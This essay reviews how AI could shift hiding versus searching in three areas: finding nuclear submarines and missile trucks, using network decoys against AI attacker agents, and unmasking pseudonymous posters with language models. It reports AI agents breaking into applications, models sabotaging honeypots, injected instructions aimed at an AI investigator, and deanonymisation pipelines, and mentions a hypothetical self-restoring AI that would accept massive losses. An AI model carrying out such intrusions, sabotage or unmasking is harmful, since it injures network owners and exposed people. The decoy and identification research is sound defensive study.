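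Longer-range missiles later let the Soviets keep their submarines in defended waters near home. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping undersea cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes him in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a survey of detection methods. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability since then, because submarines have become much quieter.

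The table gives the ranges and limits that Pimpale reports for the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar, which listens | Engine and propeller noise | The sea's own noise drowns out quiet submarines |
| Active sonar, which sends out sound | Echoes from about 50–100 km | It reveals the searching ship |
| Magnetic sensors | The steel hull, from a few hundred metres, or about 6 km with the most sensitive type | The signal weakens with the cube of distance |
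| Radar satellites | The wake at the surface, day or night and through cloud | Works best on fast or shallow submarines, and not under ice |
| Laser satellites | The hull, down to about 200 metres | Cloud and ice block the light |
| Underwater drones | A submarine close enough to follow | Weak batteries or noisy engines, and small sensors |

Better software can improve several of these methods by picking out faint signals from noise. It helps much less with magnetic sensors because the signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. Pimpale also hopes to detect neutrinos, particles from the submarine's reactor that no shield can stop. But they pass through detectors almost as easily, so detectors usually have to be very large, and one existing detector holds about 50,000 tons of water. His hope for a small detector depends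 on quantum effects that may not be physically possible.

Finding a submarine once is of little use if the searcher then loses it. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a submarine within about 2.25 miles. If a satellite detects a submarine that then travels at 10 miles an hour in an unknown direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the time since detection.

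| Time since detection | Area where the submarine might be | Minimum number of depth charges to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 square miles | 2 |
| 1 hour | 310 square miles | 20 |
| 3 hours | 2,800 square miles | 180 |
| 6 hours | 11,300 square miles | 710 |

China has about 600 nuclear warheads in total, too few to cover the six-hour area for even one submarine. The weapon's flight time also counts, although a missile launched from a nearby submarine might arrive in only ten minutes.

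To avoid losing the submarine, the searcher could send an underwater drone to follow it. AI could steer the drone for weeks without human help. The submarine can respond by passing friendly warships or listening posts that detect the drone, a manoeuvre the Soviets called "delousing". The submarine's government would then know that someone was hunting its submarines.

### Looking for missile trucks

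Russia and China also carry long-range nuclear missiles on large trucks. In peacetime these normally stay in garrisons at known locations, where a surprise attack would destroy them. They benefit from concealment only if their government sends them out in time.

The coalition that hunted Scuds in 1991 had nothing like today's radar satellites. Even commercial ones can now photograph a moving truck at night or through cloud. Pimpale estimates that one passes over a given area about every 30 minutes. A missile truck's crew can wait under a roof during each pass and drive in between. At 30 miles an hour, the truck could be 15 miles away by the next pass. As the searcher adds satellites, the crew has less time to move, and under continuous coverage the searcher could follow the truck from its garrison to its hiding place. The searcher can also launch dummy radar satellites as decoys, and the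 crew has to hide from those too.

The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a continuous tracking network in 2028. Pimpale thinks that either the United States or China could build such a network without any AI advantage, but he describes cheap ways to defeat it. Mountains block radar from some angles, and a tunnel of fine metal mesh over a road blocks it from every angle. Cameras looking straight down can see through mesh, so the hider would add cloth. The searcher might then use lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the cloth. The hider could respond by sealing and ventilating the tunnels, running its trucks on electricity or driving ordinary lorries through the same tunnels.

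Each step makes the trucks less mobile and more expensive to protect. Pimpale points out that the final result would resemble the MX plan, with missiles moving inside a fixed network of shelters. A searcher with enough warheads could hit the entire network.

### Everything at once

An attacker has to destroy nearly all the hidden weapons at about the same time, because the first explosions alert the people who control the rest. Suppose six submarines are at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, it has only a 53% chance of destroying all six. To raise that to 99%, it must reduce its chance of missing each submarine from 10% to about 1 in 600.

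The attacker has a large advantage because it can choose the day it strikes. Suppose each of the six submarines is visible to the attacker on half of all days, at random. All six are visible on one day in 64, so the attacker would wait about two months on average. If each were visible on only one day in ten, the average wait would be a million days. Pimpale suggests waiting for weather that lets laser satellites see into all the patrol areas at once. But a submarine that stays deep, or under ice, doesn't become visible when the sky clears. The hider therefore gains more from keeping one or two submarines permanently out of reach than from making all six slightly harder to see.

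Submarines of the same class also make similar noises, so a method that finds one may find them all.

An attacker might gain time by cutting communications. Submarines receive launch orders by very-low-frequency radio from large transmitters on land, which are easy targets. Some navies have prepared for this. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the government no longer exists, so cutting communications would probably delay retaliation without preventing it. An attacker might also rely on missile defence to stop the few weapons it missed, but it would have to tell warheads from decoys.

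An attacker can't rehearse the whole attack, which, like a missile defence, must work the first time. The attacker would have to coordinate satellites, submarines, drones and missiles for months without alerting its target. AI could improve the planning and simulate the attack many times, but a simulation may omit a submarine the attacker doesn't know about.

### Is concealment already eroding?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. According to a King's College London summary of Lieber's case, countries have relied on hardening and concealment to protect their weapons, but more accurate missiles have weakened hardening and a revolution in remote sensing has weakened concealment. Pimpale, drawing on their work, reports that a warhead accurate to about 50 metres needs only 5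 kilotons of explosive power to destroy a hardened silo. As silos become easier to destroy, countries have to depend more on hidden weapons, just as sensors are improving.

Lieber and Press's case is strong for trucks, which satellites can photograph directly, but weaker for submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines. Pimpale notes that Lieber and Press mention better acoustic sensors, data analysis and underwater drones without analysing their effects in depth. He also cites a 2025 study by Stefanick, who expects new technology to help submarines more than their hunters over the next 20 years.

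The Cold War record supports Lieber and Press in one respect, because it shows that a country's submarines can lose their secrecy. But Soviet submarines were noisy then and had to pass through a few narrow waters or stay in small patrol areas. American submarines are quiet and roam the deep Atlantic and Pacific. To find them as successfully as the United States found Soviet submarines, a searcher would need much better sensors or vastly more of them.

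### What physics leaves to price

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), stress that physics and countermeasures would limit even a country with much better AI. Better AI can't make seawater transparent or stop a magnetic signal from weakening with distance. However, a searcher can try to make up for its sensors' limited range by placing more of them closer to their targets.

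Suppose each underwater drone could detect submarines within 6 kilometres, the range Pimpale gives for the best magnetic sensor. Each drone would cover about 113 square kilometres, so a searcher would need at least 3,500 to cover 400,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of the Yellow Sea, and more than 3 million to cover all the world's oceans. The physical argument is therefore much stronger for American submarines than for Chinese ones that stay near home, although Chinese warships could hunt the drones there. In both cases, the searcher can make up for the physical limits of each sensor by using more of them, as far as its budget allows.

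Countermeasures can protect the hider only if it has time to deploy them. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large AI lead could build the satellites and other sensors needed to hunt submarines in two to four years. The hider could cover roads with mesh and cloth within months, but a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, even if AI did nearly all the design work. Trucks are easier to find than submarines today, but their owners can respond much faster to a new sensor. A navy may have to rely on different patrol routes, decoy submarines and slower, deeper patrols until it can replace its fleet.

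The hider also has to notice the threat. A searcher could disguise its sensors, for example by adapting internet satellites to collect radar echoes. This would be hard to keep secret for years, but the hider can't start countermeasures until it suspects something.

### If AI makes searching cheap

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that high costs, more than physics, have prevented disarming attacks. Besides finding submarines and trucks, the attacker must destroy the silos, act before the victim launches its missiles, stop any surviving weapons and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks AI could make the necessary equipment far cheaper by doing most of the research, design and administration. If the attacker alone had such AI, the hider's costs would stay the same and the cost-exchange ratio could reverse.

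The MX figures show how this could affect hiding. Soule and Davison put the cost of 5,500 extra shelters at up to $14 billion, or about $2.5 million each in 1980 dollars. If each extra warhead cost the Soviets $5 million, the Americans could offset it with a shelter for half the price. If AI made the warhead ten times cheaper but the cost of concrete and digging stayed the same, the shelter would cost five times as much as the warhead.

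Pimpale's own example, which concerns missile defence, assumes a larger fall in cost than he forecasts. He imagines a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. But he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, so neither side would have a cost advantage.

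Even a tenfold cut in costs would take more than eliminating research spending. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI reduced both to zero, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their products by about 70% to 80%.

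Pimpale expects large savings there too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few units. But a company that made thousands of star trackers could spread those costs more widely even without AI. Pimpale concedes that mass production depends on unwritten practical knowledge, which may be hard for AI to learn. He considers this the largest uncertainty in his case for finding submarines.

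The hider's costs matter just as much. Mesh, cloth and ordinary lorries are inexpensive and require little research, so cheap research would save the hider little. Pimpale's reversal is therefore more plausible where the hider needs complicated equipment, such as quieter submarines, than simple covers and decoys.

The attacker must also keep its lead long enough to prepare. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, but expects preparation to take two to five years. A rival only seven months behind could use similar AI to hide better long before the attacker was ready. The lead would therefore have to grow, which Pimpale thinks possible if AI increasingly speeds up its own development. His forecast for AI may be too cautious. He expects AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but AI agents already often finish tasks that would take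 a skilled person a day or more. Faster software development would shorten the design work, but the attacker would still have to build and launch thousands of machines.

### AI for the hider

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also strengthens deception. While a searcher can use it to combine millions of sensor readings, a hider can use it to choose which false readings to create. The MX dummies needed engineers to anticipate every signature and crews to act out every repair. AI could plan the false repairs, radio messages and journeys of thousands of decoys and keep them all consistent for years.

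The hider also has an advantage in testing its own concealment. According to Medalia's account of the MX plan, the Air Force intended to employ a permanent team of experts to look for its own missiles. They would have had better information than the Soviets and could have fixed any leaks they found. A hider with AI could do this much more thoroughly. It knows which shelters contain missiles and can measure every shelter from close up, so it can train a program on correctly labelled, close-range data. The searcher has to find the same pattern from farther away, without labels. This may help the hider find some leaks first, even if its AI is weaker.

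A hider can also create a false leak. The Americans could have made one empty shelter in each cluster slightly warmer than the others and let the Soviets discover it. If the Soviets had believed that the warmth came from missiles and attacked only those shelters, they would have hit no missiles. A more intelligent searcher would consider this possibility but might still be unable to rule it out, and that doubt may be enough to deter an attack.

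Geist's argument holds only if the hider knows roughly what the searcher can measure. If the searcher has a secret sensor, the hider may produce excellent false heat and radio signals while that sensor still detects the missiles in some other way. The hider's own tests would miss this leak because the hider wouldn't know to test for it. The argument is therefore strongest between rivals with similar AI and similar knowledge of sensors. If the searcher is far ahead, elaborate deceptions become risky because it may notice inconsistencies that the hider's AI missed, though it still couldn't predict random moves.

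### Time, and who can use it

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives hiding a more limited role. It argues that a country probably could not remove a rival's nuclear deterrent by attacking the weapons alone, partly because camouflage and decoy vehicles are cheap. The attacker would not be certain enough of success to take the risk. This uncertainty gives the hider time to develop better hiding places, which create more uncertainty and more time.

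By this reasoning, China would probably keep its deterrent even if the United States had better AI, because China has its own strong AI industry. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. According to the essay, Russia is likely to lose economic and military influence until its nuclear weapons are nearly all it has left. Smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable because they have fewer weapons to hide and depend more on other countries.

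A year's delay helps a hider only if its concealment improves faster than the searcher's sensors during that year. The essay is right that a country without good AI would struggle to keep up. It is less convincing when it treats economic decline as a way to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Its example is the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, but Russia kept Soviet nuclear weapons and other countries still had to fear them. A poor country may lose most of its influence and still be able to hide a few submarines, if it can pay to maintain them. It might also get AI from an ally, as the essay acknowledges.

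How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what it has to lose. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough. This is plausible if the attacker is a government that wants to protect its cities. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes an AI that could restore itself from backups and might accept the destruction of 99% of its side if it could rebuild from the rest. The essay's author replied that such an attacker would be willing to strike with a much smaller advantage. A democratic government, by contrast, would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response.

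## Decoys in computer networks against AI attackers

Computer networks are attacked every day, and researchers can test decoys by repeating an attack under controlled conditions, with and without them. The debate about hidden nuclear forces rests on calculation, because no country has ever tried to destroy another's. In the network experiments, the hider is the network's defender, who places fake machines and files among the real ones. The searcher is an attacker trying to break into the real ones, often an AI system in the latest experiments.

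### Fake machines and planted passwords

A honeypot is a fake computer system or account that has no legitimate users, so anyone who touches it is suspect. Defenders also plant fake passwords, keys and files, known as honeytokens or canaries. A file called passwords.txt, for example, might contain a login that gives no access but sets off an alarm when someone uses it.

Honeypots differ in how much they let an attacker do. According to *SoK*, a review of the field (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a low-interaction honeypot only simulates a machine, which makes it cheap to run and safe but easy to recognise. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system, so it is more convincing, but it costs more to run, and an attacker who takes it over may use it against the rest of the network. Many owners install free honeypot software and never change the default settings. One team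 used 20 telltale responses to find more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet.

Even a crude decoy can be a useful alarm. An intruder with a stolen password is hard to spot because they act much like an employee, and almost all the activity recorded on a large network is innocent. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that a decoy avoids this problem because no legitimate work requires touching it. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and intruders touch a decoy in half of their sessions while employees do so in one session in a million. A touch then has a likelihood ratio of 500,000, which raises the odds of an intruder from about 1 to 10,000 to about 50 to 1. However, the alarm misses any intruder who never touches a decoy.

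Security companies now recommend decoys against AI attackers in particular. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that deception was one of the few measures OpenAI recommended at that year's Black Hat security conference. Thinkst sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

### The Tularosa study

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, in which 139 professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks, each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results of 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

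Every tester faced 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but never let anyone in. The researchers also warned about half of the testers that "there may be deception on the network", whether or not their network had decoys. The table shows how the four groups did. EternalBlue is a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers had deliberately left open on several machines.

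| Group | Testers | Average attempts to use EternalBlue on real machines | Average successful break-ins reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Testers who faced decoys and also received a warning made the least progress. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist.

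Unlike many tricks, decoys can still work after an attacker has been warned about them, because the warning gives the attacker reason to doubt the real machines too. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the tester reported. On networks with decoys, 52% of the testers' commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so the testers did no better than chance.

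The evidence that warning attackers about decoys makes the decoys more effective is weaker than the evidence that decoys work. Warned testers aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys as unwarned testers did, but only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the lower number of testers attempting logins as a sign of slower progress, but the warning could also have helped some testers avoid decoys. The researchers also left out comparisons that showed no significant difference, so the warning's effect may look more consistent than it was.

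The experts Bridges and colleagues cite think a low-interaction honeypot will probably never convince a skilled human. The Tularosa decoys were low-interaction but fooled nearly everyone, perhaps because the testers had only a day. More than half of the testers said their usual jobs last a week or longer. Attacks on real machines also fail for many reasons, so a decoy that rejects every attack doesn't stand out at once.

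*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues), another controlled experiment, found that deception built into individual machines also kept people from completing a data theft.

### One touch is enough

Every Tularosa tester who faced decoys set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a break-in on a real machine. An intruder may lose everything by touching one decoy, whereas a missile defence can hit ten balloons and still succeed if it then hits the warhead. Suppose an intruder must break into five machines on a network of 50 real machines and 50 perfectly matched decoys. The chance of picking five real ones is under 3%, so the alarm is a very strong defence. If the intruder can pick a real machine 99% of the time, that chance rises to 95% and the alarm is nearly worthless.

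*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested what decoys add to ordinary security. The target was a small database with one deliberate weakness, a page that leaked the real access key. In the first trials, a small AI model with 9.7 billion parameters read the leaked key and stole the records in six requests. It never looked at the decoys, which included a fake backup file, because it had already found a way in and had no need to explore. This happened in both sessions with decoys, but two sessions are too few to give a rate.

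Ghifiardi then put the bait where the weakness had been and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model.

| Version of the system | Successful thefts | Attackers caught and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Page offers a fake key that sets off an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from closing the weakness, and the decoy added only detection. This result was almost inevitable because the system had only one planted weakness, and closing it left nothing for a decoy to prevent. A real network usually has weaknesses that its owner doesn't know about. If the fake key exposes an intruder and the defender responds in time, the intruder can't go on to look for them.

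The response to an AI attacker probably has to be automatic. In a separate trial on a cloud server, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. Manivannan and Alharthi's AI investigator took four to five minutes to write a report after someone touched a decoy. They warn that an intruder can plant instructions for the AI in text that the decoy records, such as file names. Their prototype has no protection against this.

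AI also weakens the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, preferred it and was cut off. If the legitimate users in the earlier example were AI agents that touched a decoy in one session in 1,000, the odds that a touch came from an intruder would fall from 50 to 1 in favor to about 20 to 1 against.

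### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used decoys to identify an attacker and then divert it from the real application. Before each attack, one AI agent read the web application's code and listed the places an attacker would probably try. Another planned fake pages, fake keys and hints leading to them. A simple program then monitored incoming requests, and once a client used a fake key, opened a decoy or attacked one of the predicted places, it sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret inside.

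The researchers tested this on web applications with known flaws, without telling the attackers what the flaws were. The attackers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a program that organises several AI agents into an attack team and that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these experiments. ARTEX's author released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised, no defence | Real system compromised, with defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
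|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX often found a working attack and used it on the wrong system. The program typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. The planning agents had predicted the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans, but ARTEX probed so widely that it revealed itself in other parts first. A more careful attacker might have gone straight to the flaw.

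These are large effects, but they don't show that a weaker party can protect itself from a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.8 planned the defence in every experiment, and the attacker was either Opus itself or ARTEX, which did worse than Opus even when there was no defence. The defender could also read the application's code and experiment on a private copy. The American planners of the MX shelters hoped for a similar advantage when they proposed to search for their own missiles.

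Roh and colleagues did not test a defence that detects attackers the same way but simply blocks them, so the copy may have added little. The program also recognised each attacker by its connection, which never changed. A real attacker could switch to a new address after every alarm, and the program would treat it as new. Nobody knows how well the defence would work then.

Other systems leave the real target within reach and try to keep the AI busy elsewhere. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes two of them. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during the attack that fit what the attacker has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake answers that build on one another. Roh and colleagues report that AgentSnare let no attack through on 15 tasks, even with three attempts at each. AgentTrap only reduced the attack success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, so distraction is evidently much less reliable than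 the best results suggest.

### Naming the trap and using it anyway

An AI attacker can apparently recognise a trap and still walk into it. Kerri Prinos, Lilianne Brush and Cameron Denton studied this for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security tests, by adapting *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire made for human attackers. *Honeyquest* shows people material such as a list of files and lets them mark each line as something to exploit or as a trap, or leave it unmarked.

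Horizon3.ai's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* reports that the 21 AI models in one study fell for decoys more often than human testers did. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) gives the human rate as about 37%. Even advanced models could identify honeypots and planted credentials and still attack them. This doesn't make the models poor attackers, because they were better than people at spotting real weaknesses.

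Roh and colleagues saw something similar in live attacks. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those cases, it had also correctly identified another item as a decoy. In one of the five, it noticed that a leaked administrator password was fake because the login failed, then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys. But the researchers had asked Opus to note any decoys it saw, so the instructions may explain part of the difference.

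Using a suspected trap can be a sensible gamble. If an attacker is 90% sure that a key is fake, trying it still makes sense when the gain from a real key would be more than nine times the loss from setting off an alarm. An attacker loses nothing by setting off an alarm on a questionnaire, and very little if it can return under a new address. This may partly explain why attackers use traps they have recognised. If so, smarter attackers would keep touching decoys wherever alarms had no consequences, but would stop once defenders made the consequences serious enough.

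### Attackers who know what honeypots look like

Most of the AI attackers in these experiments had no particular knowledge of honeypots. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) had three mid-sized AI models examine networks containing common free honeypots. In half of the runs, the instructions explained which responses were typical of a honeypot. The models, tools and networks were the same in both halves.

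The models correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without the explanation and 97% with it. They received nearly the same telltale responses in both cases, but without the explanation they usually failed to recognize them as signs of a honeypot. An attacker can make this improvement with a page of instructions, without a new sensor or a more capable model.

The jump from 19% to 97% exaggerates how well the models learned to tell fake from real. Most of the honeypots imitated industrial equipment, and the networks contained no real equipment of that kind, so a model that called every such device a honeypot would have scored perfectly on them. The remote-login service is a fairer test, because it was sometimes a honeypot and sometimes real. With the explanation, the models' success at spotting honeypots there still rose from 68% to 98%, and they mislabeled the real service as a honeypot only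 once, compared with seven times without it.

When the informed models had identified a honeypot and could choose whether to sabotage it, they tried to in 99% of cases. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker could disable one type of honeypot and make another report false information. A defender who relies on decoys as alarms therefore has to consider that the attacker may silence them.

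The explanation described the same well-known honeypots used in the test. As with the dummy launchers in Ukraine, a decoy design loses much of its value once the enemy has studied it. *Rouxii* doesn't test whether the models could have recognised an unfamiliar honeypot, but it makes the Tularosa result look less general. The Tularosa testers were warned only that there might be deception, which gave them a reason to worry but no way to tell which machines were fake.

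### What decoys cost an AI attacker

A decoy that the attacker eventually recognises can still waste its time and money. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentLSD*, using security puzzles in which an AI agent must break into a small website to find a hidden string of text. They added traps such as fake administrator pages and misleading hints, without changing the real solution. Agents that still solved the puzzles typically needed about 20 more steps and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (the fragments of words that models process).

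Such waste is a serious burden for human attackers. A Tularosa tester could lose much of a working day to it, but AI attackers can tolerate far more. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning cost two cents. The 20 extra steps add to this because the model rereads its earlier work at each step, but the total remains small. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 useless requests in about two minutes before it opened a decoy.

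The defender's costs are low as well. The AI planning for Roh and colleagues' defence cost about $2 per application. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose judging decoys by a cost-exchange ratio: the effort an attacker wastes divided by what the defender spends. They cut the cost of running an AI-powered honeypot by about 63%, but they haven't yet measured how much of an attacker's effort it wastes.

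They also give a formula for whether an attack is worth continuing. The attacker expects to gain p × q × V − C, where p is the chance of reaching the target, q is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the target to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, V is the target's value and C is the cost of the attack. If p is ½, q is 1 and C is $100, a target worth $1,000 gives an expected gain of $400. If decoys halve both p and q and double the cost, the attacker expects to lose $75 and should give up. For a target worth $1 million, the same decoys leave an expected gain of nearly $125,000.

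Decoys can therefore drive away an attacker looking for easy victims, but not one set on a particular target. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues accept this and say that decoys are useful against such an attacker mainly for delaying it and gathering information. While the attacker is busy in the isolated copy, the defender can watch which attack works and close the same hole in the real system.

### Do better models fall for fewer decoys?

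The ideal experiment would test the same decoys against many attackers that differed only in ability. *AgentLSD* comes closest among the live tests. Golinelli and colleagues first ran six models on 11 puzzles without traps, then tested three of the stronger ones against the same 14 traps. The table compares runs in which these three models touched a decoy with runs in which they didn't.

| Model | Puzzles solved without traps, of 55 attempts | Trapped runs in which it touched a decoy | Success after touching one | Success without touching one |
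|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 28 | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 24 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 47% | 28% | 65% |

Golinelli and colleagues conclude that models which solve more puzzles also resist traps better, but their evidence is thin. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS were only one solution apart without traps, yet traps barely affected DeepSeek and ruined many of GPT-OSS's attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved the most puzzles, 32, but it too failed some of them when the researchers tested it on five of the most harmful traps. The study ran each combination only about five times and did no significance tests. GPT-5 was also well behind the best models by the time the study appeared.

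The models differed most clearly in how quickly they gave up on a decoy. GPT-OSS typically spent about 14 steps on one, and the other two spent about four. DeepSeek touched decoys most often but usually detected its mistake and moved on. Decoys fail to distract a model like that, but they still alert the defender when it touches them. If models improve mainly by recovering faster, decoys will keep working as alarms after they stop working as distractions.

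*Rouxii* also compared three models against the same honeypots. Without the explanation, they identified 14%, 16% and 26% of the honeypots. With it, the first two identified all of them and the third 91%. The explanation made much more difference than the choice of model. All three models were fairly small, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest attackers. The 21 models in the Horizon3.ai study probably cover a wider range of ability, but they only answered questions, with no access to a network at stake.

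A far more capable attacker would presumably know all the published research on honeypots and notice many flaws that nobody has described. Decoys that exploit quirks of today's language models would probably fail early. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, uses such quirks, including models' limited memory and the way they break up words, to confuse and trap AI attackers. Other honeypots contain hidden instructions for the attacking AI, but *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

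Decoys that are exact copies should last longer than inexact ones, because attacking a machine is a form of active probing and an exact copy responds to it just as the original does. A decoy warhead with the mass of a real one is too heavy to carry in large numbers, but a defender can duplicate a whole server with some extra computing. Small differences can still remain. In seven of Roh and colleagues' runs, attackers that gained control of the copy could see names that distinguished it from the original.

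Ordinary use is the hardest feature of a real server to copy. People log in, send it files and complain when it breaks. A honeypot works as an alarm because legitimate users have no reason to use it, but an attacker who can watch the network's traffic for long enough may notice that it goes unused. The defender can write programs that imitate users, but the alarm must then ignore those programs, and an attacker who learns to imitate them can access the honeypot without setting off the alarm.

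## Pseudonyms and altered photographs against AI identification

A network's defender can replace a decoy server overnight, but people who post under a pseudonym or put a photograph online often can't withdraw what they posted, because others may already have copied it. A searcher can keep the copy for years and examine it again whenever a better tool appears. In missile defence, the attacker gains from designing its decoys after the defender has designed its system, while people hiding online have to choose their disguise before they know which tools it will face.

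### From a pseudonym to a name

A few ordinary facts often fit only one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Deanonymisation, or working out who is behind an anonymous record, used to require either structured data, such as tables of film ratings, or an investigator with hours to spend on one person.

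Lermen and colleagues used language models to do the investigator's work. One model reads an account's posts and lists clues such as the writer's city, job and hobbies. A search program then finds the people whose descriptions most closely match the list. Another model examines these candidates and either picks one or reports no match. It also rates its confidence, so the searcher can act on only the surest matches. Clues add up, as repeated looks at a decoy do, so four independent facts that each fit one person in 100 will together fit only one in 100 million.

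Guesses about truly anonymous accounts are hard to check, so the researchers mostly tested people who had revealed their identities. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a government could try a million accounts for at most $4 million.

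In a larger test, the models had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000.

| Method | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search program alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then a model reasoning briefly | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then a model reasoning at length | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Longer reasoning helped only when the searcher could tolerate very few false matches. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the paper reports 45.1% in one place and 33.0% in another for what appears to be the same test.

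These success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since everyone in the tests had been willing to publish a link to their real name. A better guide is a set of 1,250 interviews about using AI that Anthropic published with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues' agent suggested names for 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and Lermen's team judged nine to be correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews but could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most of the interviewees were not scientists with published papers to find. Wen and Li also used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a stronger one might have found more.

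### What stronger models add

Wen and Li compared models on 822 artificial interviews, which they generated from public facts about real people, so they knew the right answer each time. More reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 24.8% to 38.7%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra's from 38.9% to 48.1%. The five best set-ups, which used models from four companies, all scored between 47.0% and 48.3%.

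The similar scores suggest that these models share a limit. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found the right person in only 53% of interviews. The models were much better at recognising the evidence than at finding it. They all used the same search service and could make at most ten searches, so a searcher with more data might do considerably better. Some of the remaining interviews may contain too little information to identify anyone.

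Three of the models could also name 15% to 28% of the people without searching, because the models had learned about those people in training. Deleting an old web page would not stop these models from naming them.

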